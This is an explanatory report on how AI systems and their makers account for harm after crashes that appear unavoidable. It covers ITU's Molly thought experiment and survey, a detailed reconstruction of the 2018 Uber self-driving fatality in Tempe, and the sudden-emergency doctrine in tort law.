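# How AI systems should account for their actions after unavoidable harm

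## What an account after unavoidable harm contains, and who expects one

The Molly problem is a thought experiment about what should happen after a self-driving car with nobody in it hits a young girl, Molly, who is crossing the road alone. There are no eyewitnesses. The scenario grew out of a working group on automated driving at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, according to ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance*. A British company, ADA Innovation Lab, and the Technical University of Munich initiated it.

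Molly's case belongs to the wider subject of how people account for an AI system's actions when, by the end, it could not have prevented the harm. A *forced-choice harm* is a harm that occurs whichever available option the system takes. An *account* is all the records, disclosures and explanations that people receive afterwards. Software can produce records and explanations, but the duty to preserve them and hand them over falls on the people and companies behind it. Much of the evidence comes from driving, because cars crash in public and road law has long set out what a driver must do after a crash. The same questions arise when an algorithm allocates scarce organs, or when a software agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands) deletes a company's data.

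Earlier writing on the ethics of self-driving cars dealt mostly with the seconds before impact. Its standard example was a version of the trolley problem, in which a car must hit either five people or one. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, objected that trolley cases set aside questions of responsibility, which are among the most important in real traffic. The Molly problem begins after the collision. Almost all the details were left out on purpose, as ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) explains. An account would have to establish the missing facts, including how fast the car was going, whether Molly ran out from behind a van, and whether the car could have stopped.

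### The parts of an account and the people who want it

The *record* is whatever the car and its operator stored: position, speed, sensor output, the objects the software detected and the commands it sent to the brakes. There is no witness and the victim may be unconscious, so the record may be nearly the only evidence. *Notification* means that others learn of the crash in time to act on it, starting with the ambulance service and the police. The car must first detect the impact, because a heavy vehicle that hits a child without detecting it will drive on.

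An *explanation* gives the reasons for what happened, and it can be wrong even when the record behind it is complete. *Correction* is the resulting change to the software, the hardware or the rules for operating the car. In ITU's example of a faulty sensor, the manufacturer has to find out whether the sensor malfunctioned or its own engineers misused it. If the sensor was at fault, the manufacturer must tell the supplier, who has to trace the defect to a production process, a piece of software or another company further down the chain.

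Molly's parents will want to know whether the car detected her and whether it could have stopped. They may also need money, which they can receive without getting an explanation. Under the United Kingdom's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an injured person can claim through an insurer without suing the manufacturer, which leaves open who was ultimately responsible. In the United States, ITU expects the family to file a product liability suit unless the manufacturer settles first. The family could then get the company's files through discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other.

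Investigators need the record of the crash in a form that someone outside the company can read. A regulator has to judge whether other cars running the same software would do the same thing. The public has a simpler decision to make, whether to allow such cars on the road, and will rarely see any raw data before making it. One document seldom serves all of these people, and a company can be frank with one audience while it misleads another. The company also can't publish everything, because the record of this crash includes private information about a child.

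### Unavoidable from when, and for whom

Whether a harm was unavoidable depends on the moment considered and the standard of competence applied. Almost any collision is unavoidable half a second before impact, but very few are ten seconds before. The *point of no return* is the last moment at which some available action would still have prevented the harm. A car passes it on entering what roboticists call an inevitable collision state, in which every possible movement ends in a crash.

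For a car that can only brake, the stopping-distance formula locates that point:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here d is the distance the car needs to stop, v is its speed when the hazard becomes detectable, t is the reaction time (the delay between that moment and when the brakes act), and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. The first term, vt, is the distance the car covers before braking begins. The second is the distance it covers while braking, which quadruples when the speed doubles because the term contains the square of the speed.

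Whether a car can stop in time depends heavily on its speed and how quickly the driver or system reacts. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, on a dry road, with brakes that slow it by 7 metres per second every second. If a surprised human takes 1.5 seconds to react, a plausible figure, the car travels about 21 metres before the brakes act and 14 metres after, for a total of 35. A system that reacts in half a second stops the car in about 21 metres. If Molly steps out 25 metres ahead, the system can stop in time but the human driver cannot. At 30 km/h, the same human driver would also stop in time, because the car would need less than 18 metres.

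So the same crash can be unavoidable for a person, avoidable for a machine, and avoidable for both at a lower speed. A human driver at 50 km/h who brakes too late still slows the car to about 42 km/h before it hits Molly. The severity of the injury can still change after a collision becomes unavoidable, so an account also has to cover what the car did between that point and the impact.

The formula assumes a straight, level road and constant braking, and it leaves out steering. It also treats Molly as a fixed obstacle, though she may step back or run clear. Most importantly, it takes the speed, v, as given. The software chose that speed some seconds earlier, perhaps beside a row of parked cars with a school behind them. If that choice was avoidable and removed every harmless option, the emergency is self-created, and the law has separate tests for such emergencies.

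The standard of competence is harder to fix than the moment. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that writes common technical rules for vehicles, adopted the principle that automated vehicles shall not cause injuries or deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Bryn Balcombe, who chaired the ITU group, cautioned that people still had to define those terms, agree on them and match them to what the public expects, according to AI for Good's *Self-driving cars*, an article from a 2020 ITU event. One way to judge whether a crash was preventable is to use a *reference driver*, a modelled competent driver whom engineers place in the same situation to see whether the crash still happens. ITU doubted that the public would accept cars that are only a little better than an average driver, even if they reduced injuries.

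Some such crashes will happen under any standard. Nyholm, following Noah Goodall and Patrick Lin, points out that self-driving cars are heavy and fast and move among unpredictable people and animals, so they will not always be able to stop in time. He compares refusing to plan for such crashes to leaving the lifeboats off the Titanic because the ship was "unsinkable".

### What people expect after the crash

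The law has long set basic duties for human drivers after an accident. Article 31 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, as published by the United Nations, requires every driver or other road user involved to stop as soon as it is safe and to identify themselves to anyone else involved who asks. If someone has died or been seriously injured, those involved must try to keep the site unchanged, including any traces that could help determine responsibility. After any injury or death, they must also notify the police and wait for them. These duties don't depend on fault, so a driver who could not have braked in time has the same duties as one who was looking at a phone.

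ITU's 2021 report summarises a study by Balcombe, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl of whether people expect as much of a car with no driver. Between November 2020 and January 2021, 1,138 residents of the United States completed their online survey. Each participant read about an empty self-driving car approaching a place where the road narrows. If the car keeps its lane, it has a 0.2 per cent risk of killing five road workers. If it changes lanes, it has a 1 per cent risk of killing one. The expected number of deaths is the same either way (0.002 × 5 = 0.01 × 1).

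The researchers then varied what participants read about the aftermath. One group read nothing. A second group read that if the car hit the five workers, it would register the crash, stop, call the police and record the scene, but that if it hit the single worker, it would not register the crash and would do none of these things. A third group read the reverse. In every version the victims died, so nothing the car did afterwards could help them.

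Sixty-one per cent wanted the car to change lanes when they had no information about the aftermath. The share fell to 48 per cent when the crash with the single worker would go unregistered, and rose to 72 per cent when the crash with the five would go unregistered. This 24-point difference is large, given that registering a crash makes no difference to the people killed.

When asked directly, between 91 and 94 per cent of respondents said self-driving cars should stop at the site, call the police and record the accident. Between 81 and 91 per cent believed the cars would do so, although no rule at the time required all three actions.

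The researchers analysed only the 612 people who correctly answered a hard comprehension question, so the results describe unusually attentive readers. They also concede that participants may have valued the recording because it could make later cars safer. If so, the experiment does not show that people value stopping and reporting for their own sake. In either case, the study found strong public demand for an account.

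Demand is weaker when people are asked about paying. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, participants' preference for a car with each of the three capabilities averaged between 82 and 91, but their willingness to pay for the equipment averaged between 65 and 71. The second question named no price, so the answers don't show how much anyone would spend. ITU took the gap as a sign that the market alone might not deliver the equipment and that regulation might be needed. A plainer reason to think so is that the car's buyer, rather than Molly, chooses the equipment.

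If people think it worse to hit someone without detecting the collision, as the lane-changing result suggests, a car that follows their preferences would have to avoid manoeuvres in which it might miss one, for instance because its sensors are weaker at the side. The quality of its sensors could then determine whom it hits, which few people would want. ITU sensibly concludes that cars should detect crashes as completely as possible, so that the choice never arises.

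### The ITU group's checklist

The questions in the table below came from an open consultation on the Molly problem that ITU ran separately from the experiment. The wording is ITU's, and "recall" means retrieving stored data. The percentages come from Balcombe (2022), in *AGI Road Safety*, and the headings for situation, hazard and action follow Balcombe (2023), in *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*.

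| Group | Would you expect the software… | Share who would |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct after the crash | to be aware of the collision | 97% |
| | to stop at the collision site | 94% |
| | to indicate a hazard to other road users | 97% |
| | to alert emergency services | 94% |
| Situation | to recall the time of the collision | 99% |
| | to recall the location of the collision | 99% |
| | to recall the speed at the point of collision | 98% |
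| Hazard | to recall when the collision risk was identified | 93% |
| | to recall if Molly was detected | 96% |
| | to recall when Molly was detected | 96% |
| | to recall if Molly was detected as a human | 91% |
| | to recall when Molly was detected as a human | 90% |
| Action | to recall whether mitigating action was taken | 98% |
| | to recall when mitigating action was taken | 97% |
| | to recall what mitigating action was taken | 96% |
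| Wider demands | to have similar recall abilities for near-miss events | 88% |
| | to be barred from driving if it lacks recall capability | 73% |

The respondents were few and self-selected. AI for Good reported the same 73 and 88 per cent when about 300 responses had come in. The near-unanimity on most rows is unsurprising, since respondents give up nothing by asking for more data. The last row is more informative because it involves a trade-off. Almost three quarters would keep cars without such a memory off the road, and only 12 per cent would allow them.

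The list would help an outsider check a company's calculation that a crash was unavoidable, because it supplies most of the inputs to the stopping-distance formula. The times at which the software detected Molly and acted give the reaction time, and the car's speed and position give the distance it had left. The technical specification that came out of the group, ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), also includes the car's acceleration and, for each object the software perceives, a position, speed, classification and confidence level, most of them optional.

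The specification covers only what the software perceived, not the raw sensor data. If the software missed Molly altogether, the log would contain no entry for her, and an investigator would need the camera or radar data to find out that she had been there.

Hardly anything on the list addresses why the collision happened. It includes no question about what alternatives the software had or whether it should have been driving more slowly. ITU's 2021 report comes closer by applying a European Commission expert group's recommendation on dilemmas to Molly's case. The developer would have to show how the software predicted Molly's movements, how accurate those predictions were, and which other risks it was tracking at the time. With robust evidence, a developer might show that the collision was "essentially the best outcome that could be achieved". ITU adds that even then, people should keep trying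 to understand why it happened and to prevent another.

Near misses matter for the same reason. If a child steps out 40 metres ahead of the car and is unharmed, the near miss reveals the same hazard as Molly's case, while there is still time to fix it. Under ITU's specification, a monitoring system would detect and record such events so that people can investigate them and improve safety.

A company that assesses itself against the checklist can give true answers that don't address the points, and only someone who reads the entries one by one will notice. ITU (2022) includes one such self-assessment. Green Dino, a Dutch maker of driving simulators, compared the automated buses in a project called COLUMBUSS against 16 of the points (that version omits the speed at collision) and declared itself compliant. On alerting emergency services, it answered that the function did not exist yet. On warning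 other road users of a hazard, it answered that its software forecasts collisions, which is not the same as warning anyone. Several other answers were specific and checkable, such as time-stamped storage of every detected object.

### Owing an account without being at fault

Suppose the record is complete and proves that no competent driver could have saved Molly. Two philosophers gave reasons to think that someone would still owe her family something further. Both were writing about people, well before self-driving cars existed.

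In "Moral Luck" (1976), Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that even a very sorry bystander does not, because he was the one who did it. Williams called this *agent-regret*. It differs from guilt, since the driver did nothing wrong, and it typically brings a wish to make amends in some way. Friends will rightly tell the driver that he is not to blame, but people would think something was wrong with him if he accepted this at once and drove on untroubled. People remain connected to what they have done even when they were not at fault. For the driver, one natural way to express this is to be willing to face the family and tell them what happened.

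In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that when two duties conflict and a person can fulfil only one, the other remains a duty even though the choice was forced. She concluded that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts come up less often. She compared moral rules to the rules of a simple card game that work until two particular cards turn up together, and then give contradictory results. The players can keep the rules and stack the deck to make that pairing less likely. In Molly's case, someone should find out how the car came to have no harmless option, which requires the record, and should change whatever caused that.

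An obvious objection is that a machine does not feel regret. Williams's argument depends on what a driver feels, and there is no good reason to think a braking controller feels anything like it. If regret is all that is left to express after a blameless harm, the machine has nothing to express, and an apology written by software would be empty.

The objection is right about the car, but the duty still applies. Article 31 requires acts such as stopping, preserving traces and calling the police, which a driver must perform even if they feel nothing. Whoever decided to put the car on that road without a driver can also answer for that decision. The European expert group defined accountability as a kind of responsibility in which anyone who had a part in an event owes others an explanation of the event and of their part in it. ITU applies this to Molly by asking the developer to have a process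 ready for explaining the crash and allocating "accountability (and not blame)", and by asking the operator to report the car's behaviour to the authorities.

Williams's example of the lorry driver does not fully apply to a company. A company's role in the crash is spread over hundreds of employees, none of whom was in the car, and probably none of them is in the lorry driver's position. Marcus's argument applies more easily, because organisations can redesign the conditions under which dilemmas arise.

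ITU's example of a bad account is Boeing's after the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives found production pressure, faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment. But Boeing's statement on its settlement with the Department of Justice concentrated on the conduct of two former employees. ITU warned that readers could take this to mean the problem was gone because those employees had left.

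It has also been unclear which party the law obliges. In January 2022 the United Nations recorded the acceptance of Article 34 bis, an amendment to the 1968 convention. The article treats the requirement that every vehicle have a driver as met while an approved automated driving system is in use. On ITU's reading, the car then has no driver, because the article does not make the system one. Rules addressed to drivers therefore no longer apply to the car, and each country is left to write its own. In 2021 Balcombe told Swissinfo, in *On the road to regulating self-driving cars*, that there were also no technical standards for detecting a collision with a pedestrian.

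In June 2026 the World Forum approved the first global regulation for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system over the whole life of the product, and the framework provides for monitoring once the cars are on the road. The rules also set requirements for conduct after a collision, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to clarify them for cases where a car has to move after a crash before anyone can verify that its driving system still works.

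## Tempe, 2018: a fatal crash first called unavoidable

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. No automated test vehicle had killed anyone before. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own *automated driving system* (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human. The system was still in development, so an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if it failed.

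Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, gave the first public explanation within a day. After watching video from the car, she told the San Francisco Chronicle that it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", whether a human or a computer was driving. She said Herzberg had come "from the shadows right into the roadway", according to Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car*. She also said the operator had described the crash as "like a flash". In a second interview she called it "unavoidable", and news outlets around the world repeated her conclusion, according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*.

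Police also initially put the car at about 38 mph in a 35 mph zone, but the limit was 45 and the car had approached at about 44. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, cautioned at the time that it was too soon to draw conclusions. In the Los Angeles Times' *Uber victim stepped suddenly in front of self-driving car, police say*, he listed three possible failures: the system had not detected Herzberg, had not classified her as a pedestrian, or had not predicted that she would leave the median. The video could not show which of these had happened.

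The video was also not good evidence of what a person could have seen. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact, shoes first, so a viewer could easily conclude that nobody had time to react. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, sent staff to the site at the same hour of night and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that visibility was considerably better than the video suggested.

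Four days after the crash, police re-enacted it. An officer of about Herzberg's height stood in the road in dark clothes with a bicycle, and a colleague driving the same SUV could see the officer from 194 metres. The colleague knew what to look for and was moving at only 5 mph, so an ordinary motorist would probably have noticed Herzberg later. But the car's radar first detected Herzberg at about 107 metres, and the NTSB found that nothing blocked the view from then on.

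A retired officer had feared that Moir's early verdict would steer the investigation, but in June 2018 her own detectives concluded that the crash had been "entirely avoidable". Moir told Phoenix New Times that perhaps she should have worded her statement differently.

### The last six seconds in the car's logs

Uber gave the NTSB the data its system had recorded and a playback of what the sensors had detected, which investigators used to build a timeline. Lidar, which appears in the table below, is a sensor that measures distance with laser light and works in the dark.

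| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
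| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The system therefore detected Herzberg early, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and did not predict that she would cross. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains why. The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions, called its *tracking history*, and a goal typical of its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

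When the classification changed, the software treated the object as new and stopped using its history. Without earlier positions, it had no sideways movement to project forward, so it predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to form, the assigned goal led the software to predict, wrongly, that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Neither prediction showed that she was walking into the car's path.

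Keeping the history might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew people crossed this way. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told the NTSB they routinely saw such pedestrians. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her to the right. Three tenths of a second later, that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

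The logs also show that the car slowed from about 44 mph to 39 before impact because it was approaching a planned right turn at the next junction. Without the logs, the slowdown could be mistaken for a response to Herzberg.

The Volvo's factory-fitted modules also recorded the car's motion for a few seconds around the crash, and the NTSB found that Uber's figures agreed with them. But the modules did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the investigators depended on Uber's own records for the most revealing part of the timeline. Uber handed those records over, although they reflected badly on the company.

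### Uber's rules for emergency braking

Uber had limited how hard the software could brake. The maximum was 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), which means that the car loses 7 metres per second of speed every second. A second limit, on what engineers call jerk, set how quickly the braking could build up: by no more than 5 m/s² each second. From these limits the NTSB set out how the system handled an emergency:

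1. If preventing a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the limits allowed, the software classed the situation as an emergency.
2. It then held back any planned braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It gave the operator no alert when the second began.
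3. If, after that second, braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the car braked up to the limits.
4. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften the crash.

The third step could seldom have helped with a real obstacle. An emergency was by definition a situation that the braking the system was permitted to use could not resolve, and a second later the car would be closer. The car could brake hard only if the danger had eased in the meantime, for instance because the person had moved on or the software had revised its prediction.

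Uber added the delay because of false alarms. A system that often brakes hard for hazards that aren't there is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not stop in time. Other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in about eighteen months, although the NTSB did not link those crashes to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable on technical grounds, but it objected to combining the delay with a system that did not brake hard once a crash could not be prevented.

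Not braking hard when the software judged a crash unavoidable is harder to defend. By the fourth step, Uber's software had already spent a second checking whether the hazard was real. Even if the crash was coming anyway, hard braking could still have reduced the force of the impact.

In Tempe, action suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and then the alert sounded. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The logs don't show clearly whether the gradual slowdown had begun by then.

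### When the crash became unavoidable

The stopping-distance formula used for Molly's case also gives the point of no return in Tempe. The reaction time drops out here, because the aim is to find the latest moment at which braking could start. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, with constant braking at Uber's limit:

d = v²/2a = 19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

If the car could have braked fully from the first instant, it would have had to begin at least 1.4 seconds before impact, about the time it took to cover 28 metres. But a limit on how quickly braking could build up meant that the car took 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². It would travel about 25 metres in that time and need another 16 metres to stop. At a total of 41 metres, it had to begin braking about 2.1 seconds before impact.

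Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. For about three and a half seconds after that, the car could still have stopped before reaching her without breaking Uber's braking rules, but it did not correctly predict where she was going.

The SUV could brake harder than Uber's software was allowed to. Tempe police measured its maximum braking on that road at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which would stop it in roughly 21 metres. The logged speeds imply that about 22 metres remained when the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Under Uber's braking limits, the collision was unavoidable at that moment. Maximum braking could in theory have prevented it, but because brakes need a moment to build up force, the car would probably have just failed to stop in time and hit Herzberg at a far lower speed.

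The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much the decision not to soften the crash affected the impact speed. Braking within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. The reduction is modest because the braking had to build up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

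All these figures assume that the car had to come to a complete stop. But Herzberg was walking, and a car that only slowed down might have given her time to get clear. The Volvo SUV had factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash for the NTSB with that braking switched on, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car missed her in 17 of the simulations. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

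Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked ideally. The car was also travelling at about the highest speed its pedestrian function was designed for. However, independent evidence supports the result. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed greatly before hitting it.

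Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

### The operator and the company

With the factory braking off and its own braking restricted, Uber relied on Vasquez to deal with emergencies. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before.

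She told police that she had not been using her phones, but records they obtained from the streaming service Hulu showed that her account had been playing *The Voice*, a television talent show, throughout the trip. She told NTSB investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators note unusual events, but the tablet had logged no interaction for the last 19 minutes of the trip.

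Her lawyers later said instead that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a second phone on her knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The Hulu records alone can't rule this out because they show only what was playing, but in either version she was looking away from the road.

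An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. Detectives calculated that a driver could have stopped about 13 metres short of Herzberg, according to Gizmodo's *Uber Driver in Fatal Tempe Crash May Have Been Watching The Voice*. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond. This estimate is cautious, since it sets the deadline for braking at about two seconds before impact, apparently because a full stop takes 2.1 seconds. But a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time, so the true deadline was closer to one second before impact.

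The attentive-driver standard is open to dispute. In a critique, Visual Expert objects that the police used data on conventional drivers, who steer and brake constantly. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works become less vigilant and respond more slowly, an effect known as *automation complacency*. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. The objection weakens the case for a safety plan that depended on one person staying alert for hours with almost nothing to do, but it doesn't excuse watching television.

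Uber had further weakened that plan. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator, which let it run more cars. According to Gizmodo, a spokesperson said the second person had never been there for safety. But a second person might well have noticed Herzberg, or noticed a colleague watching a phone.

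The company also had reason to know that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them on video and dismissed nine. The NTSB found that supervisors rarely looked at the footage and found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

Arizona did little to oversee self-driving vehicles. A state committee on them had met only twice, and officials told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

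The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the state's insufficient oversight. This ordering is in some tension with the NTSB's own finding that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation. If that finding is right, Uber was relying on the part most likely to fail as its final safeguard. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

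This was a self-created emergency under the definition given earlier, because choices Uber had made months before left the car with no harmless option. How a court would treat such prior fault is a separate question.

### Who was charged

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of March 2019, the county attorney there, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, so Herzberg's family and the public could not check her reasoning. She also concluded that the collision video, which the police chief had relied on a year earlier, probably did not depict events accurately, and she asked for an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would have seen.

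The case against Vasquez went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone. According to NHPR, the prosecutor answered that her "one job" was to keep her eyes on the road. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested the competing accounts of what she had been looking at.

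Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged only the operator. The fullest public explanation came from the NTSB in November 2019, twenty months after the police chief's interviews. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### What Uber changed

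Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

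The software changes closely matched the failures in the logs. The system now kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's system was driving.

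Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. The NTSB reported that in this simulation the system classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the test itself, and its engineers had revised the software knowing how this crash had happened, so the result is weak evidence about how the new version would have handled other pedestrians. But it supports the detectives' conclusion over the chief's, because the sensor data from that night contained enough information for a car to stop in time.

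## Tests for an emergency that the system created itself

Uber's car had no harmless option in its last second because of choices that people had made months before. Lawyers, moral philosophers and engineers each have tests to distinguish such an emergency from one that happens to a careful driver. A court considers whether the defendant was careless before the danger arose. Philosophers in one tradition consider whether the person would have faced the dilemma without an earlier wrong. Engineers calculate when the collision became physically inevitable, or whether the car kept a safe distance until then. These tests can produce different results for the same crash, so it helps to try them on a simple one.

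### A child behind a parked van

A self-driving car is passing a row of parked vans at 20 mph. A child runs out from between two of them and stops in the car's path, 5 metres ahead. The car has no room to steer around her. Its brakes engage 0.3 seconds after she comes into view and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second.

At 20 mph, or 8.94 metres per second, the car covers 2.7 metres before the brakes act. That leaves 2.3 metres for braking, so it hits her at

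√(8.94² − 2 × 7 × 2.3) ≈ 6.9 metres per second,

or about 15 mph. A quicker computer would not have saved her from being hit. Even with no delay at all, the car would need 5.7 metres to stop.

A lower speed would have prevented the collision. The stopping-distance formula used for Molly's case gives 5 metres at 6.5 metres per second, so the car stops in time at or below about 14.6 mph. The collision therefore becomes unavoidable only once the child appears. To slow to 14.6 mph by the time she came into view, a car braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, would have had to start 1.2 seconds earlier, when only vans were visible.

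A company could truthfully report that its car did everything physically possible from the moment the child appeared. But that report would cover about 0.6 seconds and leave out the choice of speed, which decided the outcome.

But the arithmetic can't show that 20 mph was too fast. If the child had appeared 3 metres ahead, the car could have stopped in time only at about 10 mph or less, and at 2 metres, about 8 mph. No useful speed protects every child who might be behind a van, so someone has to decide how much caution is reasonable.

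### The sudden emergency doctrine

American courts have long made allowances for people who had no time to think. *The Sudden Emergency Doctrine in Florida* (Hollingsworth, 1969) describes an early New York case in which an employer lost his balance at an excavation, grabbed a worker's feet to save himself and injured the worker. Under the sudden emergency doctrine, a jury compares someone in sudden danger with a reasonable person who has equally little time, so a choice that turns out badly is not negligent merely because a calmer person would have chosen better.

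The sudden emergency doctrine does not apply to people who caused the emergency by their own negligence. North Carolina still uses the doctrine. The state's model jury instruction, in the UNC School of Government's *Negligence Issue*, cites a ruling that the emergency must come from something outside the person's control. It also cites a ruling that denied the doctrine to a driver who lost control on a road that had been wet all along.

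In *Myhaver v. Knutson* (1997), a leading case from the Supreme Court of Arizona, Elmo Knutson was driving through Phoenix in 1990 when another car pulled out of a shopping centre and came towards him in his own lane. He accelerated and swerved left across the double yellow line, missing that car but hitting Bruce Myhaver's pickup and seriously injuring Myhaver. The jury found Knutson not liable, and the court upheld the verdict. There was no evidence that Knutson had been careless beforehand, and drivers don't ordinarily expect to meet a car head-on in their own lane.

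The court nevertheless told trial judges to give juries a separate instruction on sudden emergencies only in rare cases. It borrowed three conditions from a Pennsylvania decision: the driver had not been negligent beforehand, the emergency came without warning, and the driver reacted without time to reflect. It also excluded routine emergencies that drivers ought to anticipate.

Children in the road often fall into that excluded group. In an earlier case about a truck that hit a 16-year-old on a skateboard, the same court rejected an instruction that drivers need not anticipate children suddenly appearing, reasoning that an event can be both unusual and foreseeable. A human driver who hit the child behind the van could therefore not rely on the doctrine. The jury would have to decide whether 20 mph was a reasonable speed beside those vans, and a school around the corner might matter more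 than how quickly the driver braked.

Some courts have dropped the instruction altogether. Colorado's Supreme Court did so in *Bedor v. Johnson* (January 2013, published by FindLaw). Michael Johnson had hit a patch of ice near Telluride, spun across the centre line and collided with Richard Bedor's car. Ice regularly formed at that spot, and Johnson knew it might be there. Witnesses disagreed about whether he had been speeding, drunk or both. The trial judge gave the instruction, and the jury found that Johnson had not been negligent.

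The majority ordered a new trial. Jurors could have thought that Johnson drove carelessly as he approached the ice and still excused him because he had not put the ice there. They might also have taken the instruction to mean that the judge had found that there was an emergency and that Johnson had not caused it. More generally, the court feared that the instruction draws jurors' attention to what a driver did during and after the emergency and away from the negligence that led to it. The ordinary rule of reasonable care under the circumstances already lets jurors consider how little time the driver had.

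In her dissent, Justice Eid found this hard to believe. Most of the three-day trial had been about Johnson's speed and drinking, and the instruction applied only to someone in an emergency "through no fault of his or her own". She may have been right about that jury, but the majority's worry is reasonable when, as in Tempe, the first public explanation rests on a video of the last two seconds.

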